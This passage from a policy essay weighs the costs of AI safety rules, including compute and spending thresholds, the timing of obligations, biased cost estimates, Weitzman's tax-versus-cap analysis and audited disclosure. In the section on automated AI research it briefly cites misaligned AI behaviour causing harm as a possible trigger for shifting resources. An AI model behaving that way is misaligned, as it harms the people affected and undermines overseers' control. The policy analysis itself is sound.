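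Their main objection to compute thresholds is that training compute no longer predicts capability well. California's SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and an amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill.

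A spending threshold also has gaps. A small company could build a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by copying a larger one. A developer might also hold its budget at $990 million to avoid the audit. The regulator could reduce that incentive by expanding the audit gradually as spending rises.

How much analysis a threshold needs depends on the duty it triggers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends cost and compute thresholds for rules such as registration, which have little downside. For rules that ban certain deployments, it calls for careful cost-benefit analysis and a way to update the criteria. A sensible policy would combine cheap registration for a wide group of developers with audits for the largest ones.

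### When to act

Giving developers more notice can make a rule cheaper, but it postpones the protection. In an earlier hypothetical example, a rule that required a million accelerator-hours cost $10 million if the work displaced paying customers and $2 million if developers had time to order more capacity. If the new capacity takes a year to arrive, delaying the rule until then saves $8 million. The delay is worthwhile only if the rule would have lowered the probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe during that year by less than 0.00008 percentage points.

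*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), from the Institute for Progress, proposes moving compute and staff from risky automated AI research to safer uses, such as serving customers or strengthening society's defences, only if an AI system crosses a risk threshold.

Their examples of possible thresholds include an AI system finding a practical way to break a widely used form of encryption, and misaligned behaviour causing more than a set amount of harm. They do not think automated research justifies such a shift yet. For now, they recommend preparing guidelines, including plans to keep AI companies commercially viable during a shift. They also recommend at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that would write the guidelines. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, that budget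 would pay for itself by lowering the yearly probability of catastrophe by 0.00084 percentage points.

Waiting can save a lot of money if the threshold works. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI research becomes dangerous, and that shifting resources costs $20 billion and prevents $200 billion of expected harm if the danger is real and none otherwise. Acting now costs $20 billion and has an expected benefit of $20 billion, so the expected net gain is zero. Acting only after the threshold is crossed has an expected net gain of 0.1 × ($200 billion − $20 billion) = $18 billion.

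If the government notices the crossing late and prevents only half the harm, the gain falls to $8 billion. If it prevents less than a tenth of it, waiting is worse than acting now. The Institute for Progress itself asks how long policymakers would have to respond if progress stays exponential. The proposal therefore depends on detecting the crossing quickly and having a plan ready.

### Biased estimates

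Developers have the strongest incentive to overstate costs before a rule takes effect. Weitzman observed that the true costs are harder to hide once the rule is in force, provided the regulator can monitor them.

A developer's incentive to exaggerate its costs also depends on whether the regulator uses a cap or a tax. Exaggerating can persuade the regulator to loosen a cap, but it can also lead the regulator to set a higher tax. In the invented example with slowly changing benefits, a regulator that believed marginal cost was 50 cents higher would ask developers to give up only 117 million hours instead of 200 million, but it would set the tax at $1.08 instead of $1.00. A developer might still exaggerate its costs to stop the tax from passing at all.

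Advocates of a rule have the opposite incentive. They can make a measure look cheap by counting salaries and invoices but not the customers and research it displaces. If a measure has $300 million of recorded costs and displaces work worth $700 million (invented figures), its break-even reduction is 0.01 percentage points, but counting only the recorded costs would put it at 0.003.

A biased estimate changes the decision only if the true figure is close to break-even. Suppose developers say a measure costs $3 billion and advocates say $1 billion. The measure then breaks even if it reduces risk by 0.03 percentage points on the developers' estimate, or 0.01 on the advocates'. If both sides agree that it reduces risk by 0.1 points, both should support it, and if they agree on 0.001, neither should. If the reduction is between 0.01 and 0.03 points, better evidence about the cost is worth paying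 for.

**Audited disclosure.** The Institute for Progress wants companies to publish how they divide their compute between training, other research and serving customers, but it opposes requiring this by law. Voluntary figures would help with rough cost estimates. A regulator that plans to base a costly rule on them should have an auditor check them, including any figures for the work that safety measures displace.

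A regulator could run a pilot by requiring a new test for one model release, or by having some developers start six months before others, and measure the delay and the staff time. With so few developers, the comparison would be rough, but it could still be valuable. In Weitzman's formula, halving the typical error about marginal cost divides Δ by four. In the example with steeply rising harm, the penalty for wrongly choosing a tax would fall from $75 million to about $19 million.

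The agency should publish low and high estimates with the assumptions behind them, and say whether its decision would change anywhere within that range. Publishing the assumptions lets critics challenge a particular input, such as the value of displaced compute, instead of just offering a rival total.

**Scheduled revision.** Weitzman's comparison of taxes and caps matters because regulators can't change their choice right away. The more often they can correct a tax or a cap, the less it matters which one they chose. But if every cost saving leads to a stricter rule, developers have reason to hide or delay savings. A regulator can weaken that incentive by setting review dates in advance and letting developers keep what they save until the next review.
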